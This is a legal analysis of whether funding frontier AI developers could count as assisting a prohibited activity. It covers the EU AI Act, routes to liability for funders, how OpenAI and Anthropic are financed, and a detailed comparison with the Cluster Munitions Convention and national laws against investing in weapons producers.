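# Could financing frontier AI development count as assisting a prohibited activity?

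## What assistance means in law and who funds frontier AI

A person who helps someone else commit a wrong can share legal responsibility for it. Lawyers call this accessory liability, and the help can be money. For example, a court may treat a bank as an accomplice if it lends money for a factory that makes banned weapons, even if the bank never handles a weapon. Treaties between states, criminal codes and the law of damages all include this idea, but each has a different test for it.

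Accessory liability requires a principal act, which is the prohibited activity being assisted. If the law permits an activity, paying for it is normally lawful too, whatever the funder knew or hoped. No treaty prohibits the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, as a whole. A fund that buys shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, two leading American developers, therefore does not assist an activity prohibited by international law merely by paying for the training of a stronger model.

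That answer covers only development itself. A developer can still break ordinary law, for instance by selling a product that injures people, and a funder who helped with that particular wrong could face a claim. The answer could also change if a treaty or statute outlawed some kinds of AI development, which would supply the missing principal act. Or a legislature might prohibit the funding outright, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill of September 2026, would do for AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks.

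### What the EU AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, looks more like a ban than any other law already in force. Since February 2025 it has prohibited certain practices that *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, groups as manipulation, exploitation, and social control or surveillance. Two more prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026 under an amending regulation, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The law firm Cooley says they target "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The list now has ten entries, according to *Chapter II*, a reference page on the Act, and a breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

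All ten listed practices concern AI systems that someone places on the market, puts into service or uses. Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time. Training comes before any of these steps, so a company does not breach Article 5 by training a model of unprecedented ability. The article becomes relevant only if somebody supplies or uses the result for a listed practice. General-purpose models have carried separate duties under the Act since August 2025, as Cooley notes, but those duties regulate a lawful activity.

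Article 5 also provides little basis for pursuing a funder. It binds providers and deployers, roughly the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, and an investor as such is neither. If a start-up sold a nudifier app, that would be a prohibited principal act, but national law would determine whether the start-up's backers shared responsibility for it. Authorities have been slow to act even against the companies that the article does bind. About a year after the first bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action and that enforcement powers were spread across many national bodies.

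### Five legal routes to a funder

Suppose that some future rule did prohibit a kind of AI development. Five sorts of law could then make a funder answer for it.

An assistance clause is a treaty provision that forbids members to assist, encourage or induce anyone to commit the principal act. Several disarmament treaties contain one, including the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The clause binds the states that have joined the treaty, and enforcement falls mostly to the other members, who can ask for explanations and complain at the treaty's meetings. A treaty reaches private investors, such as pension funds, only through national law, usually a statute that extends the state's obligation to people and companies. Without such a law, a state may be in breach of the treaty while its banks continue to lend lawfully.

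The law of state responsibility also binds only states, but it does not depend on a clause in any particular treaty. A state that knowingly helps another state break international law can be responsible for the help, provided that the act would also be unlawful if the helping state did it. The injured state enforces the rule through diplomatic claims, countermeasures, or the International Court of Justice where that court has jurisdiction. This leaves a gap for AI because the leading American developers are private companies. A state that funds a private company is not helping another state unless a government directs the company closely enough for the company's conduct to count as the government's own.

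Individuals can be criminally liable for complicity, and in many countries companies can be too. Prosecutors bring these cases in national courts or, for crimes such as genocide and war crimes, sometimes in an international court. The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so it could try a bank's directors but not the bank. The act being assisted must be a crime, and a breach of an administrative rule often is not.

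In a civil aiding and abetting case, victims sue the helper for damages. The helper can be a company or an individual over whom the court has jurisdiction. Victims do not need a government to agree that the case is worth bringing, so this is the most likely way for a funder to face a claim that officials would never have pursued. The plaintiffs still have to prove an underlying civil wrong and the funder's part in it.

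Unlike the other four, a financing ban prohibits funding itself. It binds whomever the statute covers, typically the banks and investors of one country, and a regulator or prosecutor enforces it. The enforcer does not have to show that a share purchase amounts to assistance, or that the funded activity is illegal where it takes place. US rules already bar some American investment in advanced Chinese AI, although the Chinese companies developing it break no Chinese law by doing so.

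### Four questions to ask of each case

The treaties, trials and lawsuits in which someone tried to hold a financier responsible differ widely, but the same questions apply to all of them:

- Does the law prohibit a principal act?
- Does the rule name funding, or only assistance?
- What must the funder know or want?
- How close must the money be to the act?

The first question is enough to resolve most present-day claims about frontier AI. The second determines how much is left to argue, because if a rule mentions only assistance, an investor can reply that buying shares is not assisting.

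Some legal systems require only that the funder knew the help would serve the wrongful act (a knowledge standard), while others require that the funder wanted it to (a purpose standard). A bank that lends to a manufacturer, knowing that the plant makes banned weapons but caring only about the interest, has the state of mind needed for liability under the knowledge standard but may well lack it under the purpose standard. Most investors want a return and are indifferent to how it is earned, so the choice of standard can decide a case before anyone examines the funding.

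The closeness of financing to a prohibited activity is harder to measure. Direct financing goes to the activity itself, such as a loan for a weapons production line. Indirect financing goes to a company that carries on the activity among others, for example through its shares or bonds. But money is interchangeable, so a loan for new offices frees the company's own cash for the production line. The distinction also fits AI developers poorly. An arms manufacturer may earn a small share of its revenue from a banned product, whereas a specialist AI developer does little besides building and selling models. Buying the developer's shares is indirect financing in form, but the company has little else to spend the money on. Google and Amazon, by contrast, have enormous other businesses that the money could fund.

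### How frontier AI is financed

The sums are very large, and they arrive in several forms that the law may treat differently.

Selling shares is the most visible source of funding. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds of the offering at about $93.5 billion before costs. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. About $91.6 billion of the proceeds went to the company. Just under $2 billion went to existing shareholders who were selling, so it did not fund the company. Private investors had already put in $65 billion in May.

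OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. In March 2026 it announced $122 billion in committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). It then postponed a stock market listing and went back to private investors, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that the first $11 billion of the new round came in at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had wanted up to $30 billion at $1.5 trillion. By 12 November the round had reached $15 billion, according to CNBC, as cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

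Much of this capital comes from companies that also sell the developers their computing power. In OpenAI's March funding round, Amazon agreed to provide $50 billion and the chip maker Nvidia $30 billion. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced these investments together with computing deals with both companies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. The milestone condition could matter a good deal under a future ban, because an investor who pays when a developer reaches a given capability would find it hard to claim not to know what the money was for.

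Anthropic's arrangements are similar. Alongside the public offering, seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of its stock privately. They bought Class N shares, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as held mainly by strategic business partners and carrying almost no voting rights. Such holders supply capital and machines but can do little to change the company's course by voting. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

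Some financing involves no transfer of cash. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of quarterly rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the contract, Anthropic cannot draw on the notes for cash and the interest is added to the debt. Broadcom is both lender and equipment supplier, so a law that applied only to transfers of money might not cover this arrangement.

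Debt also pays for data centres and the chips inside them, and the borrower is often a separate company. In June 2026, *Anthropic's S-1* (Augment) described a reported $36 billion deal, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, in which a company created for the purpose would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment had no confirmation that the deal had closed. Developers also borrow in their own names. OpenAI has a credit line of about $4.7 billion from a group of international banks, which it had not used as of March. Anthropic relies more on rented cloud capacity, while OpenAI more often buys chips and servers itself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Others must therefore finance the hardware that Anthropic rents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's computing commitments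 at roughly $800 billion, compared with the $141 billion it had raised before the listing.

Governments own some of the investors. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, and Temasek, which Singapore's government owns, joined OpenAI's March round, and MGX took part again in November. Treaties bind the owners of such funds directly, so an assistance clause could apply to a sovereign wealth fund even without a national statute. Whether the fund's purchases count as acts of the state would depend largely on how much control the government has over them.

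The public now owns part of the industry too. OpenAI raised over $3 billion from individuals through banks in March. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares (MarketWatch, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026). More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the index, and market estimates put their purchases at about $6 billion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected*, 2026).

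### Four imaginary funders

This report compares the legal rules using four hypothetical funders of a single developer, which is assumed to train frontier models and do little else.

A venture fund buys newly issued shares, so its money goes directly to the developer, whose management can spend it on training, salaries or anything else. The fund studies the business before investing and knows what the developer is trying to build.

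A bank may finance a data centre by lending to a separate company that owns the building and leases it to the developer. The bank then has no contract with the developer, but the loan papers specify what the money will build. They may not specify whether the machines will train new models or only run existing ones for customers, and a ban on development might treat those two uses differently.

A cloud company that supplies computing power in return for shares is the funder closest to the prohibited activity, because it provides the means of training. It can also see how much capacity the developer uses and may be able to cut off the supply, which no ordinary shareholder can do.

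A pension fund tracks an index that includes the developer, so it did not choose the company individually and cannot easily sell the shares without giving up the index. It buys the shares from other investors, so none of its money reaches the developer. Its defenders would say that it does not finance the developer. Critics could reply that steady demand from such funds supports the share price, and a higher price lets the developer raise more from its next issue of stock.

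## Does the cluster munitions treaty forbid investment?

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have never agreed on whether it bans investing in the companies that make these weapons, and governments have already argued about funders like these four. The convention, which states adopted in Dublin in May 2008, bans making, keeping, transferring and using cluster munitions. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters small bomblets over a wide area, and bomblets that fail to explode can kill civilians years later.

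### The wording of Article 1(1)(c)

Article 1 lists what members must never do "under any circumstances", including using, producing and stockpiling cluster munitions. Its assistance clause, Article 1(1)(c), also forbids them to "assist, encourage or induce anyone to engage in any activity" that the convention prohibits for members. The convention does not define "assist", and the clause does not mention loans, shares or any other kind of finance.

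The omission matters because the manufacturers are all outside the treaty's member countries. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) counts 112 members and lists 18 countries outside the treaty that produce the weapons or reserve the right to, including China, India, South Korea and the United States. Banks and pension funds in member countries can invest in companies there. Switzerland joined in 2012, but UBS, Credit Suisse and even the Swiss central bank kept investing millions in producers afterwards (Graf 2022, *Explosive Investments*).

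A member that helps a manufacturer make cluster munitions breaches the treaty even if the manufacturer acts lawfully at home. The clause forbids helping "anyone" do what members themselves may not do. South Korea has not joined, so a South Korean factory breaches no treaty by making cluster munitions, but a member that helped the factory would breach this one. A treaty on AI with the same wording would cover help to a developer in a country that had refused to join.

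If buying shares is assistance, a government that buys a producer's shares for its own pension fund breaches the convention. Article 9 also requires members to take all appropriate measures to implement the convention, including criminal penalties. Graf concludes that members must not invest themselves and must stop private investors within their jurisdiction from doing so. That conclusion depends on whether "assist" covers buying shares. If it does not, Article 9 does not require members to prevent private investment.

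### What the negotiators discussed

The negotiators argued at length about how the assistance clause would affect joint military operations. The United States had announced that it would not join, and its NATO allies worried that their troops would breach the clause by fighting alongside American forces that used cluster munitions. The negotiators therefore agreed on Article 21, which permits military cooperation with countries outside the treaty. According to Graf, they did not discuss investment at all. At the end of the Dublin conference, the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, asked every state present to declare that the convention prohibited investment, but at first none did.

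Both sides can use this record. Supporters of a ban can argue that nobody asked to exclude money from "assist", an ordinary word that usually includes it. Sceptics can argue that states would surely have discussed a duty as large as supervising every bank and pension fund in the country if they had meant to accept it. The idea was already familiar to them, since Belgium had passed a law against financing the producers in 2007. Graf also cites a 2012 study by the legal scholar Koningisor, who compared the assistance clauses of four weapons treaties and concluded that states had deliberately kept the phrase vague.

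The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for interpreting treaties, allows interpreters to use drafting history under Article 32 to confirm a meaning reached by other means or to resolve an ambiguity. The drafting history of the cluster munitions convention can do neither here. States also could not record their disagreement by a reservation, a formal declaration that excludes or modifies a treaty provision for the state making it, because the cluster munitions convention does not permit reservations.

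### What "assist" ordinarily means

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Graf starts with the dictionary, which defines "assist" as to help, aid, further or promote. He reasons that an investor who funds a manufacturer helps it stay in business, and so helps it make the weapons. He adds that the Russian text, which is equally authoritative, uses an imperfective verb for helping, a form that describes an action without implying that it succeeded. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an almost identical clause, and Graf cites a standard commentary on that convention, which lists "financial resources" among the forms of assistance.

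Article 6 also shows that money can be assistance under this treaty, because it asks members that can to give affected countries technical, material and financial assistance. But Article 6 is about grants, whereas an investor buys an asset in the hope of a profit. The dictionary definition of "assistance" does not settle whether that counts too.

Graf's reading is also hard to limit. A customer who buys the manufacturer's civilian products helps it stay in business, as does the firm that supplies its electricity, but few people would call either an accomplice in making bombs. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban, proposes a limit. It counts as assistance any act or omission that "proximately contributes" to a prohibited activity, meaning that the connection can be indirect but must be reasonably close. Someone must still show that a particular share purchase meets this test. Human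 Rights Watch argues only that private investors often provide important support to producers.

The clause's other two verbs, "encourage" and "induce", add little. Graf accepts that encouraging or inducing someone means acting in the expectation that they will then do a certain thing. A lender that finances a bomb production line has that expectation, but a bank that makes a general loan, or a fund that buys shares, mostly expects a return. Some banks' loan agreements even forbid the borrower to spend the money on internationally prohibited weapons. Graf's case for covering ordinary investment therefore depends entirely on "assist".

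The wording around "assist" in Article 1 does not settle whether the ban covers investment. Graf and Human Rights Watch stress the breadth of "never under any circumstances", "anyone" and "any activity". Those words extend the ban to every situation, recipient and kind of prohibited activity, but they do not broaden the meaning of assisting. A sceptic could also note that the preceding paragraph forbids members to transfer cluster munitions "directly or indirectly", while the assistance clause lacks those words. Human Rights Watch draws the opposite inference, that a clause without this qualification covers both direct and indirect help. The drafters in Dublin also left out the phrase "in any way", which appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on assistance. Graf reports the leading commentary's explanation that they were cutting redundant words and had joint military operations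 in mind.

The treaty's purpose favours a broad reading of its ban on assistance. The preamble commits members to ending "for all time" the suffering that these weapons cause, and a member that banned production while its banks paid for production abroad would work against that aim. But every broader reading serves the purpose better than a narrower one, so purpose alone cannot show where assistance ends. The members also limited their aim by allowing military cooperation with users of the weapons and letting one another keep some munitions for training in clearance.

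These arguments are strongest for direct financing. A loan for a cluster munitions production line would almost certainly assist production. Stuart Casey-Maslen, a legal scholar who has written commentaries on several weapons treaties, makes a similar distinction when reading a matching clause on nuclear weapons. He concludes that it prohibits funding a weapons programme but not all investment. Graf finds this surprising because Casey-Maslen had earlier read such clauses more broadly.

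### What governments have declared

The Vienna Convention also requires interpreters to consider how the parties have applied a treaty since they made it, so campaigners have spent years collecting states' interpretive statements. In April 2012, Human Rights Watch counted 20 states that regarded investment in production as prohibited assistance and five that had passed laws against it, in *Interpretative Issues and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Stop Explosive Investments, a campaign that works with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, put the figures at 28 and 10 by August 2017 in *Stop investments in cluster munitions producers*, and at 37 and 11 in its 2019 factsheet, *Banning investments in cluster munitions*.

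ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, lists 38 states with statements and 11 with laws. Ecuador is the only addition to the 2019 list, and the survey records no new statements in its latest reporting period.

The two lists have no states in common, so together they contain 49. Graf reached the same total in 2022 and saw a clear trend towards his reading. One of the 49, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has signed the convention but not ratified it, which leaves 48 of the 112 members, or about 43%. Even that may be too high, because a parliament can forbid investment without believing that the treaty requires it to.

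The statements also differ in what they cover. Lebanon's is among the broadest. It says assistance "includes investment in entities engaged in the production or transfer of cluster munitions", and it would also forbid investing in a company that finances such an entity. Montenegro told a meeting of the parties that any investment in producers is "a contravention of Article 1 (1) c", according to Stop Explosive Investments' *States call for divestment during annual meeting Convention on Cluster Munitions*. As worded in the 2019 factsheet, the statements of Guatemala, Madagascar, Malawi, Malta, Peru and Zambia also explicitly say the treaty bans investing in or financing the companies themselves. Most of the others refer to investment "in the production" of cluster munitions, which could mean buying a manufacturer's shares or only paying for the production line.

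Several richer countries used narrower wording. The United Kingdom said its bill would prohibit "direct financing". Canada mentioned "knowingly and directly investing" in production. France included indirect financing if the financier knows about the manufacture or trade. Australia's attorney-general explained that investors would commit an offence only if they intended to assist the development or production of the weapons. Few ordinary shareholders would meet this purpose standard. Norway said that investing in producers "may fall within the scope" of the prohibition. Colombia's statement covers investment by governments but does not mention private money.

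Some entries hardly amount to legal interpretation. Denmark said that responsible investors should respect international norms, including the convention. In 2012 Human Rights Watch had listed Denmark among the states that denied the treaty covers investment. The Gambia said that states "could do more" to stop such investment, which is a policy proposal. ICBL-CMC list Mauritania and Trinidad and Tobago among the 38 states with a view on investment, but also among those that have never given a view on any disputed point of interpretation.

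Germany, Japan and Sweden take the opposite view, that the convention does not prohibit investment in production. ICBL-CMC reports their position but not their reasons. The obvious reason would be that neither the clause nor the negotiations referred to finance. Yet Swedish government pension funds have fully or partly divested from the producers, and financial institutions in all three countries have acted to stop such investment. Divestment is weak evidence of how a state reads its obligations, because a government can think an investment is wrong, or bad for its reputation, without thinking that a treaty forbids it.

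Graf's case is weakest where he relies on Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention, under which later practice counts in interpreting a treaty. The provision covers only practice that establishes the parties' agreement, but three members openly disagree and more than half have neither made a statement nor passed a law. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that practice falling short of agreement can still serve as a supplementary aid under Article 32. The statements and laws therefore carry some weight, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2020 recommendation that members prohibit investment as a form of financial assistance. Together they make Graf's reading defensible, but not binding on a member that rejects it.

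### Whether a shareholder helps to make the weapon

The main objection to treating investment as assistance is that money is fungible, or interchangeable. Suppose an engineering company earns 2% of its revenue from cluster munitions and the rest from civilian machinery, and an investor buys $100 million of newly issued shares. If the company divided the money in proportion to revenue, $2 million would go to munitions. But if the munitions line was already running at full capacity, the investment may not have increased production at all. If the line was short of cash, the investment might have paid for far more than $2 million of production. An outsider cannot tell which happened, and a court may hesitate to call someone an accomplice to an act that would have happened in the same way without them.

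Graf answers that financial institutions virtually never finance a specific controversial weapon. They provide arms manufacturers with general corporate funding, which the companies can spend as they like. This money sustains every business line because it helps pay their shared costs. If the clause covered only loans for a named project, banks could avoid it by leaving the project out of the contract.

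A loan agreement that excludes prohibited weapons achieves little, since the borrower can spend the bank's money on machinery and its own on bomblets. This is a good reason not to rely on the purpose a contract states for the money. But the ease of evading a narrow rule is mainly a reason to write a broader one. It does not prove that states accepted the broader rule in 2008, or that every investment makes a difference to production.

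The Stop Explosive Investments paper goes further and claims that the producers cannot survive without investment. Graf's analysis of the campaign's own data does not support this claim for investment from member countries. In 2018 the campaign's researchers traced $8.77 billion of investment in seven producers, over 90% of it from China and South Korea. Seven institutions in member countries accounted for $27.5 million, or about 0.3%. Norinco, a Chinese producer, had never issued publicly traded shares or bonds. Graf warns that the true totals are probably higher, because most loans are confidential and the researchers omitted small holdings. Even so, most of these producers could probably have continued without investment from member countries.

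Investors had more success with companies that had other business to protect. Singapore Technologies Engineering stopped making cluster munitions in 2015, and its president explained that investors often asked about the company's position. ICBL-CMC partly credits such inquiries for similar decisions at Lockheed Martin, Textron and Orbital ATK in the United States and Elbit Systems in Israel. This shows that investors can influence what a company makes, which is some evidence that their support matters to it. But the effect may not last. The US Army has since approved buying an Israeli-designed cluster munition that Elbit said it had discontinued. The Army is importing some parts from Israel, though ICBL-CMC could not establish whether the original manufacturer is involved.

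The argument about fungible money applies only if the manufacturer receives money from the investment. It receives money when it issues new shares or bonds. A bank that underwrites the issue, by promising to buy whatever other investors do not, also helps the money reach the manufacturer. But when a fund buys existing shares on a stock exchange, the manufacturer gets none of the money.

Graf's dictionary argument concerns an investor who provides funding to the firm, so it does not apply to buying second-hand shares. Those purchases still have a weaker link to the firm, because demand supports its share price. But one pension fund's purchase will rarely move the price enough to matter, and it would be hard to prove that it "proximately contributes" to production in Human Rights Watch's sense. Thousands of funds together may well have an effect, but the clause applies to what each fund did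 individually.

The interpretive statements mostly do not make this distinction. Read naturally, Lebanon's and Malta's cover both kinds of purchase, since someone who buys shares from another investor has still invested in the company. The campaign's researchers also count all the shares an institution holds, however it acquired them. The case against second-hand purchases therefore depends much more on what some governments have declared than on the ordinary meaning of "assist".

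If an AI treaty copied the clause, the argument that money for the company may not be money for the prohibited activity would be weak for a specialist developer and stronger for Google or Amazon. The argument that a company receives nothing when investors buy its shares from other investors would protect many shareholders of either kind of company. Buyers of the new shares in Anthropic's November 2026 offering funded the company directly, but an index fund that buys the same shares on the Nasdaq in December gives it no money.

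### No ruling from a court or from the members

No international court has decided whether Article 1(1)(c) covers investment, and the members have not settled the question at their meetings. Their 2015 Dubrovnik action plan called on them "to consider enacting" national laws against investing in producers, and their 2021 Lausanne plan encourages such laws. Both plans leave these laws optional. If the members had agreed that the convention already prohibited investment, they could have reminded one another of their duty to enforce the prohibition. But the mild wording may have been the most that Germany, Japan and Sweden would accept, so it does not show that the other members share their view.

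In September 2024, the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Statement on Interpretive Issues at the Convention on Cluster Munitions* warned members at their annual meeting that the lack of a uniform understanding was undermining the treaty, and asked them to keep time for the subject at future meetings. In July 2026, the presidency circulated a draft review of the convention's operation for a conference in Vientiane that September. Its section on national measures discusses legislation at some length but doesn't mention investment. According to a passage still in square brackets, which mark unsettled text, no member had raised a formal compliance concern under Article 8 during the period under review. If that is correct, no government used the treaty's own procedure during that period to challenge another over the investments of its banks or pension funds.

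### Lithuania's withdrawal

Lithuania's government decided in July 2024 to leave the convention, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. No state had before left a treaty that bans a whole class of weapons on humanitarian grounds. Lithuania had never used, produced or stockpiled cluster munitions, but it argued that the regional threat had grown and that it needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools". More than 47 states expressed concern and regret, according to ICBL-CMC, and a draft five-year plan from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) calls on members to prevent further withdrawals. Vanuatu has since joined, bringing membership back to 112.

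Since Lithuania's withdrawal, the convention no longer gives its government any reason to stop Lithuanian funders from financing a producer, whichever reading of "assist" is right. The withdrawal did not change the balance of opinion on investment, because Lithuania had never stated a view.

Lithuania's departure did not change the rules for investors in other countries. If a Lithuanian company began to make cluster munitions, the remaining members would still be barred from assisting "anyone" in doing so, and a loan to it from a Belgian or Irish bank would raise the same question as a loan to a South Korean manufacturer. Under an AI treaty with this wording, a country could leave to build a prohibited system, but its developers could still lose their foreign investors if the remaining members treated finance as assistance.

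Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty took effect six months after it gave formal notice. A loan for a data centre usually runs for years, so if a ban on frontier AI development had similar exit terms, a bank's government could join or leave it before the loan was repaid.

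## National laws against investing in cluster munitions, and how they are enforced

A parliament can ban financing for cluster munitions before the treaty's members agree on what "assist" means. Belgium did so in 2007, and campaigners list ten other countries that have followed. A background sheet from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) counts 12 members with such laws, one more than the campaigners do. The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) counts 33 members with specific laws to implement the treaty, so most members that have legislated did not include a ban on investment.

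### What the laws cover

Stop Explosive Investments' *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions* compared the eleven laws as they stood in 2018:

| Country and year | Who must comply | Financing covered | State of mind | Index funds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2007 | Everyone | Loans to producers, guarantees, and own-account purchases of their securities; unrelated projects exempt | None specified | Exempt | 1 month to 5 years in prison, €100 to €25,000, or both |
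| Ireland, 2008 | Managers of central government money | Producers' shares and debt, and funds likely to hold them | Duty to "endeavour to avoid" direct holdings and to check funds first | Index derivatives allowed | None specified |
| Italy, 2011 | Everyone | Financial assistance to production, undefined | None specified | No special rule | 3 to 12 years and €258,228 to €516,456 |
| Liechtenstein, 2013 | Everyone | Money for the weapons; shares and bonds only as a way round that ban | Wilful breach | No special rule | Up to 5 years or a monetary penalty |
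| Luxembourg, 2009 | Everyone | Financing of cluster munitions, undefined | Knowledge | No special rule | 5 to 10 years; €25,000 to €1 million |
| Netherlands, 2013 | Financial firms active in Dutch markets | Loans to producers, their securities and stakes in them; unrelated projects exempt | None; firms must take "adequate measures" | Exempt if producers are under 5% of the index | Fine of €500,000 as a starting point, €1 million at most |
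| New Zealand, 2009 | Everyone in the country; citizens, residents and companies abroad | Assets of every kind, for development or production | Intention or knowledge | No special rule | Up to 7 years, NZ$500,000, or both |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis, 2014 | Everyone in the country; citizens and companies abroad | Funds for development or production | Intention or knowledge | No special rule | Up to 10 years, EC$50,000, or both |
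| Samoa, 2012 | Individuals and companies, including Samoan citizens and residents abroad | Assets of every kind, for development or production | Intention or knowledge | No special rule | Up to 7 years, a fine, or both; a larger fine for companies |
| Spain, 2015 | Everyone | Financing of the weapons "by any means" | None specified | No special rule | Apparently none for financing |
| Switzerland, 2013 | Everyone | As in Liechtenstein | Wilful breach; accepting the possibility is not enough | No special rule | Up to 5 years, a monetary penalty, or both |

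The most important difference is whether a law bans funding the company or funding the weapon. Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands ban funding the company. A Dutch regulator only has to show that the borrower makes cluster munitions, so it is no defense for the bank to argue that its money paid for something else. The other eight laws refer to financing the weapons or their production, and a bank that made a general loan can still make that argument. Since lenders almost never finance a specific weapon, as Graf noted, a law that covers only such loans bans very little.

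Italy's Law 220 of December 2021 has since banned funding the manufacturers themselves and extends to companies that work through subsidiaries or affiliates, according to Stop Explosive Investments. The bill took more than a decade to pass. Parliament had backed an earlier version in 2017, but the president asked for changes to its penalties.

The laws that ban funding companies that make cluster munitions have large exceptions. Belgium and the Netherlands both let a bank finance a specific project that has nothing to do with cluster munitions, if the company confirms this in writing, but that financing can still free up the company's other money for making them. The Dutch rule also covers any parent that owns more than half of a producer, because otherwise a manufacturer could put its munitions business in a subsidiary and raise money through the parent.

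Index funds benefit most from the exceptions. Belgium exempts any fund whose stated policy is to follow an index. The Dutch exemption applies when cluster munitions producers make up less than 5% of the index, which is usually the case. The same threshold in a law on frontier AI would help index funds far less, because Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and other developers make up much more than 5% of the main American indices. A Dutch pension fund that tracked one of these indices would have to stop tracking it or find a version that excludes those companies.

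Luxembourg's law bans financing cluster munitions only when it is done "knowingly", a condition that the banks helped to shape. The first draft banned "direct or indirect financing". In June 2008 the associations of bankers and investment funds objected that a bank could never be completely sure that a client or a transfer had no link to cluster munitions, and proposed "knowingly financing" instead. Under the final wording, a bank that asks few questions about its borrowers is legally safer than one that investigates them, unless a court treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

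Ireland's law covers only money that parliament provides from the state's Central Fund, not private investments. A manager of that money may keep shares in a producer of cluster munitions after establishing that the company intends to stop making them.

### Direct and indirect financing in Switzerland, Liechtenstein and the United Kingdom

Swiss law distinguishes direct from indirect financing more explicitly than any of the others. Article 8b of the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on War Materiel* (1996), which parliament added in 2012, bans direct financing, meaning loans, gifts or similar advantages granted to pay or advance the costs of developing, making or acquiring prohibited weapons. Article 8c defines indirect financing as taking a stake in a company that does any of these things, or buying its bonds or other investment products. It bans indirect financing only when it is used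 to get around Article 8b.

Under the German and French texts, an investment breaches Article 8c only if the investor intends it to circumvent Article 8b. The official English translation, which has no legal force, reads as if the investment's effect alone could be enough. Suppose a manufacturer needs 50 million francs for a bomblet production line. A Zurich bank that lends the money for that line breaches Article 8b. If the bank refuses the loan but buys 50 million francs of the manufacturer's bonds so that the line can go ahead, it breaches Article 8c. If it buys the same bonds to earn the interest, it breaches neither article, even if it knows about the line.

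A general corporate loan may fall outside both articles. It is hard to call direct financing because it does not pay specifically for the weapons, and the definition of indirect financing lists only stakes, bonds and other investment products.

The penalty clause, Article 35b, narrows the offence again. Under ordinary Swiss criminal law, people act intentionally if they think a result possible and accept it. Article 35b excludes this form of intent and requires something closer to certainty or purpose. A banker who only suspects that a loan will pay for bomblets, and approves it anyway, therefore commits no offence under the clause.

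The Swiss government had wanted an even narrower law. When two parliamentary motions demanded a financing ban in 2009, it replied that only direct financing could be covered in practice, because nobody could check with reasonable effort whether money invested in foreign shares indirectly financed a banned activity. The Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Für ein Verbot der Finanzierung von Kriegsmaterialproduzenten»*, a 2019 message to parliament, reports this reply and says that parliament accepted the argument. But the argument applies only to a law that bans funding the weapon itself. A ban on holding shares in companies named on a list doesn't require tracing the money, though someone has to decide which companies belong on it.

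Campaigners have tried several times to remove the circumvention condition, which they say makes the ban unenforceable because nobody can prove what an investor intended. The Swiss National Council, the lower house, rejected one attempt by 124 votes to 64 in 2016. A much broader popular initiative then proposed barring the central bank, foundations and pension funds from financing any company that earned more than 5% of its revenue from war materiel, including conventional arms. The Federal Council warned that pension funds would have to give up well-diversified funds, and voters rejected the initiative in November 2020.

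The latest attempt, a full ban on indirect financing of prohibited weapons, came closer, but the National Council rejected it by 92 votes to 81 in June 2023, as Ackermann (2024) records in *Verbot der indirekten Finanzierung von verbotenem Kriegsmaterial (Pa. Iv. 22.416)*. The majority said the proposal raised too many problems of definition and would hit companies whose goods have both civilian and military uses. Supporters cited an estimate from ICAN, a campaign against nuclear weapons, that Swiss institutions had indirectly invested 6 to 8 billion francs in prohibited weapons in recent years. The estimate covers nuclear weapons, so it is a poor guide to investment in cluster munitions alone.

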